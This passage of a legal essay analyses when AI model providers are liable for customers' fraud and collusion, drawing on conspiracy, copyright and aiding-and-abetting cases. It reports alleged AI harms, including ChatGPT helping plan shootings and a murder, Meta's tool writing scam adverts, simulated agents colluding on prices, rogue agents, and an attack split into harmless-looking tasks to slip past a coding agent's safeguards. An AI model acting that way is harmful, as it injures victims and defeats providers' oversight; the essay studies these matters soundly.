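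The justices distinguished the cases largely by the goods sold. Anyone could buy sugar, but morphine could legally be transferred only on official order forms. A large sugar order may come from a busy bakery, but a village doctor has no lawful use for thousands of morphine tablets a month, so the company knew from the size of Tate's orders what he was doing. Discounts can also attract new lawful customers for sugar, but for morphine they mostly increase illegal sales, so the company's sales methods helped to prove that it wanted the illegal trade to grow. It also had a "stake in the venture", because it knew these profits could come only from Tate's crimes.

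The Court still accepted in a footnote that a supplier does not necessarily join a conspiracy by continuing to sell even restricted goods to a buyer it knows is breaking the law, if the supplier does nothing to stimulate the purchases.

### An answering service in Los Angeles

*People v. Lauria* (California Court of Appeal, 1967) is a useful comparison for hosted model providers because Louis Lauria also sold a continuing service, and he admitted knowing that prostitutes used it. His business took telephone messages for its customers, including nine or ten women he knew or suspected were prostitutes. He knew that one of them, Terry, was paying for 500 calls a month. When police asked about such customers, he replied, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them."

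In *People v. Lauria*, the court held that knowingly providing a telephone answering service to prostitutes was not enough for conspiracy. Without direct evidence that a supplier means to further a crime, a court may infer it from the supplier's special interest in the crime. Signs of such an interest include inflated prices, a product with no lawful use, and sales to criminals that are out of proportion to any legitimate demand or make up much of the supplier's business. Lauria charged standard rates for a service that nurses and photographic models also used, and prosecutors had shown no unusual volume of business with prostitutes.

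But the crime in *Lauria* was prostitution, a misdemeanour, and the court thought a serious crime might be different. An answering service that knowingly kept taking messages for kidnappers collecting a ransom, or for people passing counterfeit money, might be guilty on its knowledge alone. The judges did not decide whether this was true of every felony, and they were particularly doubtful about acts that are wrong only because a statute prohibits them. Defrauding pensioners seems much closer to passing counterfeit money than to an offence of that kind, so a provider that knew a gang was doing this and kept serving it would have less protection under *Lauria* than the case's outcome suggests. The court's remarks about felonies were not necessary to its decision, however, so later judges need not follow them.

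### From the video recorder to file-sharing

In the copyright case *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a film company had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur* and advertised it to theatres. The Supreme Court held the company liable when theatres showed the film because it had actively sought the unlawful use. The Court contrasted the company with a liquor seller who merely knows that a customer may break the law.

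In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax, a home video recorder that owners used to copy television programmes, though its seller had not sought infringing use. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of a staple article of commerce, meaning an ordinary product suitable for substantial lawful use. He held that selling a copying machine does not make the seller liable if the machine is merely capable of substantial uses that do not infringe copyright. Recording a programme to watch later was such a use. The vote was 5–4, and Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) recounts that the justices had first voted 5–4 the other way.

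Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and most users copied music and films illegally. The companies kept no central index of files and could not control the software after distributing it. The Ninth Circuit ruled that *Sony* protected them because the software also had lawful uses.

In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses. There was strong evidence that the defendants, Grokster and StreamCast, had this aim. Both had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had forced to close. Neither had tried to develop a filter for infringing files, and both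 earned more from advertising as people used their software more. The Court added that neither knowing about infringement nor providing ordinary support, such as product updates, would be enough on its own to make a distributor liable.

### Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record companies sent more than 163,000 notices to Cox, an internet provider. Each reported that someone had shared music illegally through a particular subscriber's connection. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with warnings and ended with disconnection. In those two years, it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

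A jury awarded the record companies about $1 billion, a little under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, ordered a new trial on the amount. It rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat fee whether or not they infringed. But it upheld the contributory infringement verdict, reasoning that Cox had knowingly kept serving repeat infringers to avoid losing revenue.

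On 25 March 2026 all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, who had also written *Taamneh*, held for seven of them that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intends people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts (inducement) or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, which Thomas defined as one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, however weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

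The ruling displaced a test that appeals courts had used since 1971, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Thomas's main reasons were that the Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability and that the Court did not want to extend such liability beyond its precedents.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting copyright owners to two theories. She wrote that *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting. She would have required proof that Cox intended to help its users infringe, which judges can sometimes infer from what a defendant knew. But the notices identified only the connection used, so after three notices about a family home, Cox would not know whether the infringer was a parent, a child or a neighbour with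 the Wi-Fi password. It would know even less about who was infringing through connections to hospitals, universities or smaller internet companies.

Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach and argues that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a video recorder and had no further contact with the buyer, while Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could act on what it learned. This criticism is good and applies even more to a hosted model, whose provider receives the text of each request. However, AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* treats the extension of the *Sony* standard to continuing services as the point of the ruling, and the majority's language supports that reading.

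### How far courts have carried Cox

Lawyers disagree about what *Cox* means for AI companies. AEI expects developers to escape contributory liability when users decide for themselves to generate infringing content. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests the ruling could instead help publishers. If intent is the test, they might argue that a model built to write like a particular author is itself an inducement to infringe. That argument seems weak for a general model, since imitating a style is not the same as copying a book, and companies aim to produce fluent text, which serves many lawful users.

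The closest early decision concerns NVIDIA, which offers customers a toolkit for building language models. Authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts for downloading The Pile, a training dataset that contained their books. In a brief on the ruling, NVIDIA (2026) argued that the download was an optional setting in a general toolkit and that inducement requires something like promoting the product as a tool for infringement.

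A federal judge in California rejected both arguments in May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he examined the scripts instead of the whole toolkit, and the plaintiffs had alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. He also treated advertising as only one example of inducement, so developing and distributing the code could be enough. But he dismissed the vicarious liability claim, with permission to amend it, because the plaintiffs had shown only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books.

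A photographer sued Twitter, alleging that it had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the judge let the claims proceed because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This distinction is hard to reconcile with Thomas's rule, since ignoring a notice neither encourages infringement nor removes a service's lawful uses. Like the NVIDIA decision, the ruling came before either side had proved anything.

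In August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal opposed an attempt by the AI company Midjourney to use *Cox* to narrow their copyright suit. They argued that *Cox* still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

*Cox* is a copyright ruling, and its influence beyond copyright is uncertain. Ochoa predicts that defendants will rely on it in trade mark cases, where a company can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing. Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* (2026) reports that the parties in a dispute about software that gets around technical locks on copyrighted works disagree about whether the ruling applies.

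Thomas's reliance on the Copyright Act's silence resembles the reasoning in *Central Bank*, and neither binds state judges deciding the pensioners' claim. Sotomayor's reasoning about unidentified users would not help a provider whose investigator has read the gang's messages, because the investigator can see the fraud even if nobody knows who runs the account.

### Where a foundation model falls

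The provider's best argument is that most uses of its model are lawful. People use the same model to write software, translate letters and plan holidays, which makes it more like sugar than the morphine in *Direct Sales*. A provider's own usage rules do not weaken that comparison, because the restrictions that mattered in *Direct Sales* came from the law. However, the NVIDIA decision shows that a claimant may be able to isolate one component and ask what lawful uses it has.

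The provider can also argue that it treats all customers alike. Posted prices and standard terms give it no special interest in a customer's crimes, and the lack of such an interest helped Lauria. Volume discounts should not matter much, since they are as normal for computing as for sugar. Equal terms would be a weaker defence if the product attracted a disproportionate number of wrongdoers, as Direct Sales attracted convicted doctors.

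A claimant would reply that Falcone's sugar did not distil anything, while the model itself performs the harmful act. This distinction matters less than it appears, because the Betamax also made the copies and its owner only pressed a button. But the owner chose the programme, whereas a fraudster may ask only for a convincing message and leave every word to the model. In copyright cases, claimants sometimes sue the AI company for direct infringement. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* describes Perplexity's argument that it cannot be liable for its system's automated responses to users. Direct liability is less promising for the pensioners, because fraud requires an intention to deceive, which the provider's staff did not have.

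The claimant's other argument is that the provider can refuse individual requests. Cox could only warn a household or cut off its internet access, and Ochoa calls a cutoff a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. A hosted provider can decline one message and answer the next, so refusing burdens the customer much less. Under *Grokster* and *Cox*, however, failing to prevent misuse does not by itself prove intent. A provider that refuses suspicious requests also has evidence that it discourages misuse, even if some misuse gets through because it looks innocent.

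### Four products

A general model sold on standard terms is the easiest case for the provider. The provider would not be liable under either test in *Cox*, because the model has extensive lawful uses and the provider does not encourage wrongdoing. *Falcone* also favours the provider if the deployer is several steps removed from it, as the distillers were from Falcone, who sold only to grocers. The main risk comes from *Lauria*'s remarks on serious crimes, and it arises only if the provider knows what a particular customer is doing.

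Many providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. The customer uploads examples, and the training runs automatically. If a gang uploads transcripts of successful scam calls and none of the provider's employees see them, the gang has done the tailoring and the provider has supplied another general service. But if the provider's engineers read the transcripts and adjust the model until it persuades more pensioners to move their money, the provider has helped tailor it to fraud.

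Even then, the model might not count as tailored in Thomas's sense, because it could still write ordinary letters. His test depends on whether a service has significant lawful uses, not on whether someone customised it for one buyer. But the engineers' work would be strong evidence of inducement, and under the common law it would show both knowledge and direct help. A provider that trained the same model to teach a bank's staff how scammers talk would have an obvious lawful explanation.

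An agent toolkit advertised for evading rules could make its seller liable even if most buyers use it lawfully, because under *Grokster* a product's lawful uses do not protect a seller shown to have promoted unlawful ones. Advertising that the agents can get past websites' limits on automated visitors might encourage breaches of those sites' terms, but it is weak evidence that the seller meant to encourage fraud. A promise that a bank's fraud team will never notice the agents comes much closer to encouraging the gang's crime. If a separate firm sells the toolkit, its advertisements do not show the model provider's intent unless the provider approved or helped write them.

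Releasing model weights is like selling a Betamax recorder, because the provider has no further contact with the user. Many providers also charge nothing for the weights, so they have little stake in how anyone uses them. But a provider that encourages misuse cannot use its loss of control as a defence, since Grokster could not control its software either. Releasing a model without safeguards would be weaker evidence of unlawful purpose than encouraging misuse. In *Grokster* the lack of a filter counted against the companies only alongside other signs of purpose, and researchers have lawful reasons to study a model that doesn't refuse. Advertising the release to people who want to deceive pensioners would be evidence of unlawful purpose.

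### Ferry version E

In version E, the provider sells the ferry companies a product that uses one company's confidential data to set another's fares. The provider might describe this as its general model with a fare-setting interface and point to the model's many lawful uses. A judge who followed the NVIDIA decision would instead examine the component that pools the companies' data. Some pooling may be lawful, such as training on year-old data, which RealPage's proposed settlement would allow. It is much harder to think of a lawful reason to use a ferry company's unpublished fares for next weekend when recommending a fare to its rival.

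*Direct Sales* is a better guide than *Cox* for the passengers' claim because it is about when a supplier's sales prove that it joined a conspiracy. In *Direct Sales*, the Court cited *Interstate Circuit*, the film distributors case, for the point that a tacit understanding can be enough. The passengers would still have to overcome *Falcone*. A provider that knows how its own product works does not necessarily know that the ferry companies have agreed to keep fares up, and if they have not agreed, there is no conspiracy among them for it to join.

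The way the provider sells the product could supply that proof. If its sales staff tell each company that the others have signed up, and press any company that undercuts the recommended fares to raise its prices to match, the provider is stimulating the wrong, as Direct Sales did with its stickers and discounts. A fee set as a share of the extra fare revenue would also give it a stake in the venture. If it charged a flat fee and left companies free to ignore the recommendations, the passengers would have to rely mainly on the design of the pooling. That would still be better evidence than the prosecutors had against the sugar dealers, since Falcone did nothing to adapt his sugar for distilling.

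## What a model provider knows about misuse

A provider that pools its customers' fares at least knows how its own product works. It usually knows much less about what its customers are doing, and most of the doctrines discussed so far depend on that knowledge. Often a provider knows more than that some customers are swindlers, but less than an investigator who has read the gang's messages. For example, software may have flagged an account, or a bank may have complained.

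### Four kinds of knowledge

A locksmith who knows that a few of the people who buy his lock picks are burglars has general knowledge, or awareness that some users do wrong. If a customer tells him which house he plans to enter, the locksmith has specific knowledge, or awareness of a particular wrong or wrongdoer. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who lacked it, because a reasonable person in the same position would have found out. A locksmith who never wondered why one man bought new picks every week may have constructive knowledge, even if he suspected nothing. Of the *Model Penal Code*'s levels of culpability, constructive knowledge is closest to negligence.

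Wilful blindness means believing that a wrong is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A locksmith is wilfully blind if he is almost sure that a customer is a burglar and changes the subject whenever the customer starts to explain what the picks are for.

The leading American case, reproduced on FindLaw, is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had invented a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied SEB's design. He found none that the fryer infringed, and Pentalpha began supplying the fryers to an American company that undercut SEB's prices.

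SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe. The appeals court had thought it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. By eight votes to one, the justices rejected that standard but upheld the verdict, because the evidence also met a stricter two-part test for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The strongest evidence of deliberate avoidance was that Pentalpha did not tell its lawyer it had copied SEB's product. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented because he did not accept that wilful blindness is a form of knowledge.

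Both parts of the wilful blindness test limit its use against a model provider. A safety manager who reads that an account is almost certainly running a scam and orders staff to close the file without opening the messages is wilfully blind. A manager who cuts the review team to save money is not wilfully blind, even if the cut lets more scams through.

### What each doctrine asks for

The doctrines differ in the knowledge they require and in whether knowledge is enough.

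| Doctrine | What the helper must know or intend |
|---|---|
| EU cartel rules | Knows of the others' conduct, or could foresee it and accepts the risk; also intends to contribute |
| US hub-and-spoke conspiracy | Knows that the competitors mean to act together, and joins their plan |
| Civil aiding and abetting under *Taamneh* | Is generally aware of a role in something unlawful, and knowingly assists an actual wrong |
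| Aiding a fraud under California common law | Actually knows of the specific wrong |
| English civil liability | Knows the essential facts that make the act wrongful, and procures it or shares the design |
| Contributory copyright infringement after *Cox* | Intends people to infringe; knowledge is not enough |
| New York's law on rent software | Recklessly disregards the landlords' agreement |

Neither general nor constructive knowledge is enough under any of these rules, although the European test comes close to accepting constructive knowledge because it covers what a firm could have foreseen. Wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge in American criminal law and, since *Global-Tech*, in at least some civil cases. Proving it does little to help a copyright owner after *Cox*, because a company can avoid learning about infringement without wanting it to happen.

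### How a provider finds out

An alert from automated monitoring is often the first sign of misuse, but a single alert may be weak evidence. Suppose one conversation in ten thousand involves fraud, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. A million conversations would contain 100 frauds. The detector would flag 90 of them along with 9,999 innocent conversations, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. A manager who ignores one such alert does not believe that fraud is highly probable, and so does not meet the first part of the *Global-Tech* test. Repeated alerts about the same account are much better evidence.

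Once an employee has reviewed an account and understood that it is being used for fraud, the provider has specific knowledge of that fraud, since a company ordinarily knows what its staff learn on the job. A decision to ban the account is strong evidence that an employee had understood the fraud.

Some providers publish reports on the misuse they discover. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. The group had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Such a report proves that the provider knew of the operation it describes, though the provider has usually closed the accounts by the time it publishes. If another group later tries the same method, the report proves only that the provider had general knowledge of this kind of misuse.

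Tests before release also give the provider general knowledge, because no customer is using the model yet. A provider might learn that its model writes unusually persuasive scam messages, or that several copies of it collude when setting prices in a simulated market.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI encourages providers to test their models for collusion, through a prompt that DLA Piper noted in its Safety and Security chapter. Providers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission explains that this chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models. A provider that ran a hundred simulated markets in response to the prompt and found collusion in thirty would still not know whether any real company was colluding.

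The test result would matter more in version D, where monitoring flagged the ferry agents' messages. Staff who knew about the thirty markets would struggle to dismiss the alert as implausible. In Europe, the result would also help the Commission show that the collusion was foreseeable. But a provider that responded by retraining the model or warning its customers would have good evidence that it had not accepted the risk.

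Complaints from victims, banks and police can give a provider specific knowledge if they contain enough detail. A pensioner who reports only a caller's false name gives the provider little to search for, but if she forwards the messages, staff may be able to find the account that produced them. Signatories to the Code, whose text is included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, agree to tell users and downstream companies how to report serious incidents, and to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

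The Code requires signatories to record some of this information. They must report an incident to the EU's AI Office within ten days of becoming aware that their model was involved in a death, and within fifteen days for serious harm to health or property. These duties also apply if a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, which is a lower threshold than the knowledge that California requires for aiding a fraud. The reports must include relevant patterns from monitoring, and signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. A claimant who obtained it could learn when the provider began to suspect that its model had caused harm. DLA Piper considers it unsettled whether a serious breach of competition law would have to be reported.

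### What removes that knowledge

Under a no-retention contract, automated filters can still block a request as it arrives, but staff can't read past messages or look for a pattern in them. Moving a customer onto such terms after a series of fraud alerts might be evidence of wilful blindness, but offering them is not, because hospitals and banks have good reasons to want them.

Resale through cloud platforms shifts knowledge of misuse from the firm that trained the model to the cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models that other firms trained. When the cloud company runs the model, it holds the customer's account and processes the requests, and the firm that trained the model may see little more than its share of the revenue. That firm then resembles the gunmakers in Mexico's suit, who sold to distributors and could not tell which dealers were supplying traffickers.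 The cloud company is closer to a provider that hosts its own model.

A provider that releases its weights may still hear about misuse from victims or journalists, but even specific knowledge gained after release has limited legal effect. Under *Halberstam*, a defendant must be aware of its role in the wrongdoing when it helps, and a provider that learns of a fraud a year after release gave its help before it knew. The provider could be liable for later help, such as sending the group behind the fraud an improved version or technical support.

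### Harm spread over many accounts

In the pensioner fraud, each victim sees only her own messages, her bank sees a customer moving her own savings, and police in forty towns may each have a single complaint. But if all two hundred agents use one provider's hosted model, the provider handles every message and may be the only party besides the gang that could recognise the frauds as a single operation.

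A model provider can detect a fraud gang that spreads its agents across many accounts only by comparing those accounts. Forty accounts might share a payment card, or use nearly identical instructions with a different bank's name in each. One account might receive a pensioner's details that another had just produced. A system that scores each conversation separately would miss these links. But comparing accounts also means searching through honest customers' activity, and contracts may restrict it. If the gang divides its agents between two providers, each provider sees only part of the evidence.

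A provider that has all the evidence of a misuse but has never connected it does not clearly have specific knowledge of that misuse. American courts disagree about whether a company knows something that no single employee has worked out. Wilful blindness doesn't apply unless someone at the provider suspected the connection and stopped others from checking it.

The ferry companies have better access to the evidence than the pensioners do. In version B, each company could read the messages that its own agent sent and received, so the provider is not the only party that could discover the collusion. But no company can see what the other agents told one another. The provider could see the messages of ten agents if it looked at them together.

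### Whether a knowledge test rewards not looking

Suppose a gang that defrauds pensioners has accounts with two model providers. The first employs fifty investigators, who discover the gang in March, but a backlog delays the closure of its accounts until April. The second checks nothing, and the gang's accounts there stay open all year. If liability depends on knowledge, pensioners who lost money between March and April may have a claim against the first provider, while those defrauded through the second have none. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise providers to keep fewer records and hire fewer investigators.

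Wilful blindness covers only part of the problem. It would apply to a provider that switched off monitoring for an account because it expected to find fraud there. But a provider that never monitored anyone has no belief about any particular account, so it has nothing to avoid confirming. Its general knowledge that some customers commit fraud does not meet the *Global-Tech* test, which requires a belief that the relevant fact is highly probable.

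Legislators can remove the advantage of not knowing about misuse by requiring companies to look for it, as they already require banks to watch for suspicious transactions. The Code of Practice is a partial example for AI, although signing it is voluntary. Its reporting deadlines run from when a signatory becomes aware of its model's role in an incident, so a signatory that learns less reports less. Signatories also commit to reviewing police reports and other outside sources, which limits this effect.

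Another approach is to protect companies that monitor. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had excused CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which limits online services' liability for other people's content and protects good-faith removal of objectionable material.

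A similar rule for model providers could treat an automated alert as insufficient proof of knowledge by itself, or protect a provider that acts on its findings within a fixed time. Without the time limit, a provider could read a gang's messages, leave the accounts open and cite its monitoring as a defense.

### The Florida State University suits

Courts have begun to receive claims that raise these questions. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs, told him when the student union was busiest, and explained how many victims a shooting needs to attract national coverage.

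Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* quotes Joshi as saying that "OpenAI knew this would happen." She meant that similar things had happened before, so this is an allegation of general knowledge. For knowledge about Ikner in particular, her complaint relies on his conversations as a whole. Orlando Weekly quotes its claim that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or that OpenAI never properly designed it to recognise the threat. Failing to connect the evidence is almost the opposite of having specific knowledge, so this argument fits a product defect or negligence claim better than an aiding and abetting claim.

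OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that gave Ikner publicly available facts, and that the company shared his account information with the police after the shooting, as Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* (2026) reports. OpenAI's motion to dismiss argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied to a free-speech defence by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026.

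Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI on the facts, arguing that someone afraid of school shootings might well ask what would happen after one, that most people who consider suicide never attack anyone, and that it is unclear whether ChatGPT had access to Ikner's earlier conversations when he asked the later questions. These are good reasons to doubt that any one question revealed his plan, but they are less persuasive about the whole series, particularly if it included the questions about the guns and the student union that Joshi describes.

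A survivor of the attack, Reese Gourley, filed another suit against OpenAI in August 2026 (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation of the company in April (Claims Journal 2026). In June the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). A federal judge sent that civil suit back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so state judges will have to decide whether OpenAI's alleged knowledge is enough for aiding and abetting.

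### Tumbler Ridge and the banned account

The suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, rest on much stronger evidence of knowledge. An eighteen-year-old killed eight people there on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but the shooter opened another and kept using the service. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

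Dozens of victims and relatives sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia joined them in September. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) describes the province's complaint as being about the failure to notify the authorities. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that staff flagged the communications as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused. If that is true, specific people at OpenAI knew about a specific user eight months before the attack.

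The claimants allege negligence, so they do not have to prove that OpenAI knowingly assisted the shooter. A claim for aiding and abetting would be harder to prove, because banning an account ends the help the provider gives through it. The claimants would have to show that staff knew who was behind the second account, or what that person was using it for. The pensioners would face the same difficulty if the provider banned the gang in March and the gang returned in April with new names and payment cards.

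OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that British Columbia's courts should hear them because the witnesses, records and most of the relevant institutions are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute, applies to ChatGPT. Her order did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

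These suits also illustrate the incentive not to monitor users. The claimants can point to the ban and the staff's alleged recommendation because OpenAI monitored its users. Without monitoring, it would have no record of a warning, though a claimant might then argue that failing to monitor was careless.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a North Carolina complaint alleging that ChatGPT drew up a personalised plan for a woman to murder her husband. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these complaints also mention "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and that Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

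Apart from the complaints about rogue agents, these cases concern individual people talking to a chatbot. None of the rulings so far addresses a group of agents that cause harm together, or a provider that could have discovered the harm only by comparing its customers' accounts.

### Meta's advertising tools

The most detailed judicial discussion of what an AI company knows comes from *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a case about fraudulent adverts. Investors lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings after swindlers used adverts on Facebook and Instagram to draw them into WhatsApp groups and persuaded them there to buy the nearly worthless shares. The investors alleged that Meta's generative AI tool, Advantage+ Creative, had written some of the false text. They counted at least 86 variations of adverts featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America analyst.

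On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, in California, let claims against Meta for aiding fraud and for negligence proceed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces his two-part reasoning on knowledge. The first part concerned Meta's review of adverts before publication. He called the adverts "facially ridiculous" because they promised free share tips and daily returns several times what the American stock market earns in a year. If they had passed review, a jury could infer that Meta actually knew of the fraud. Meta replied that its review relied heavily on automated systems, but the judge held that a company cannot disclaim knowledge by giving the first check to software.

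His other reason would apply more broadly. He thought there was at least a factual dispute about whether Meta learned of the fraud when a swindler asked the tool for an advert with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits. On this view, a request to a model can give its provider knowledge even if no employee reads it.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the judge for passing quickly over when a machine "knows" something, and for not properly examining the claim that automated review is a form of wilful blindness, if that is what he meant. The criticism is sound, because under *Global-Tech* wilful blindness requires a defendant to deliberately avoid learning a fact that it believes is probable, and a company that scans every advert is usually trying to find fraud. Still, the judge had a reason to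 resist Meta's argument, because otherwise a company could escape knowledge altogether by replacing its reviewers with software. One compromise would be to attribute an automated finding to the company only when its own procedures treat the finding as reliable enough to act on, for example by suspending an account.

### Section 230 after Bouck

Meta's main defence was Section 230, which does not protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. The judge found it plausible that Meta had helped to create the adverts, relying partly on a Reuters journalist's experiment. The journalist asked the tool for an advert about 10 per cent weekly returns, and the tool added lines about escaping life from one pay cheque to the next.

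The judge treated the tool's language as Meta's creation, although he accepted that the tool would not have produced it without the swindlers' prompts. By the same reasoning, a model provider could not rely on Section 230 for the messages that its model wrote to pensioners, even if it argued that a gang's instructions were their real source.

On the same day he reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a suit by financial professionals whom similar adverts falsely showed endorsing Chinese penny stocks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) dismissed the complaint under Section 230. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, not that Meta's AI had written them. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities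 Fraud Risk* quotes the judge calling this theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". Section 230 can therefore protect a company that distributes a fraudster's message without protecting one whose model composes it.

If the company is treated as the creator of its model's text, it could also be liable as a primary wrongdoer for text that none of its staff had seen, according to the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter. A claimant who alleges aiding must prove knowledge, but some direct wrongs, such as false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, do not require it, though fraud does.

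On 11 June 2026 the same judge dismissed the investors' case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars most class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made some of the false statements, but that argument made their case a securities fraud suit. Another judge followed the ruling on 17 July in two related cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*. An older suit over adverts that impersonated the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest also survived a Section 230 defence in 2024. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that this suit has reached the stage where the parties exchange evidence.

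The pensioners would not meet the obstacle that ended *Bouck*, because they moved savings into the gang's accounts and bought no shares. They would have more trouble proving that the provider knew about the fraud. A polite message about a suspicious payment looks like ordinary bank correspondence, whereas a celebrity's promise of free money looks fraudulent. Even a judge who accepted that a company can know something through its software would need some evidence that the provider's software had detected the fraud, perhaps from an alert on one account or a comparison of many.

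## Agents that coordinate without any human agreement

The pensioners in the fraud case can at least accuse the gang. Passengers in some versions of the ferry case may have nobody to accuse, because no manager ever agreed to fix a fare. A model provider could build a defence on this that would answer every doctrine discussed so far:

1. A facilitator is liable only if somebody else has committed a wrong.
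2. Fixing prices is a wrong only if two or more parties agree to do it, and agreeing takes a mind.
3. In law, software has no mind and cannot be a party to anything.
4. No human being agreed to the fares.

If all four premises hold, nobody fixed any prices and the provider cannot have helped anyone to do so.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe the same gap in copyright law. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user's request was lawful and too general to count as copying, and the developer can point to the *Sony* rule on products with lawful uses.

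The fourth premise is a question of fact. Experimenters have tested how far agents coordinate when nobody has asked them to.

### Prices without contact

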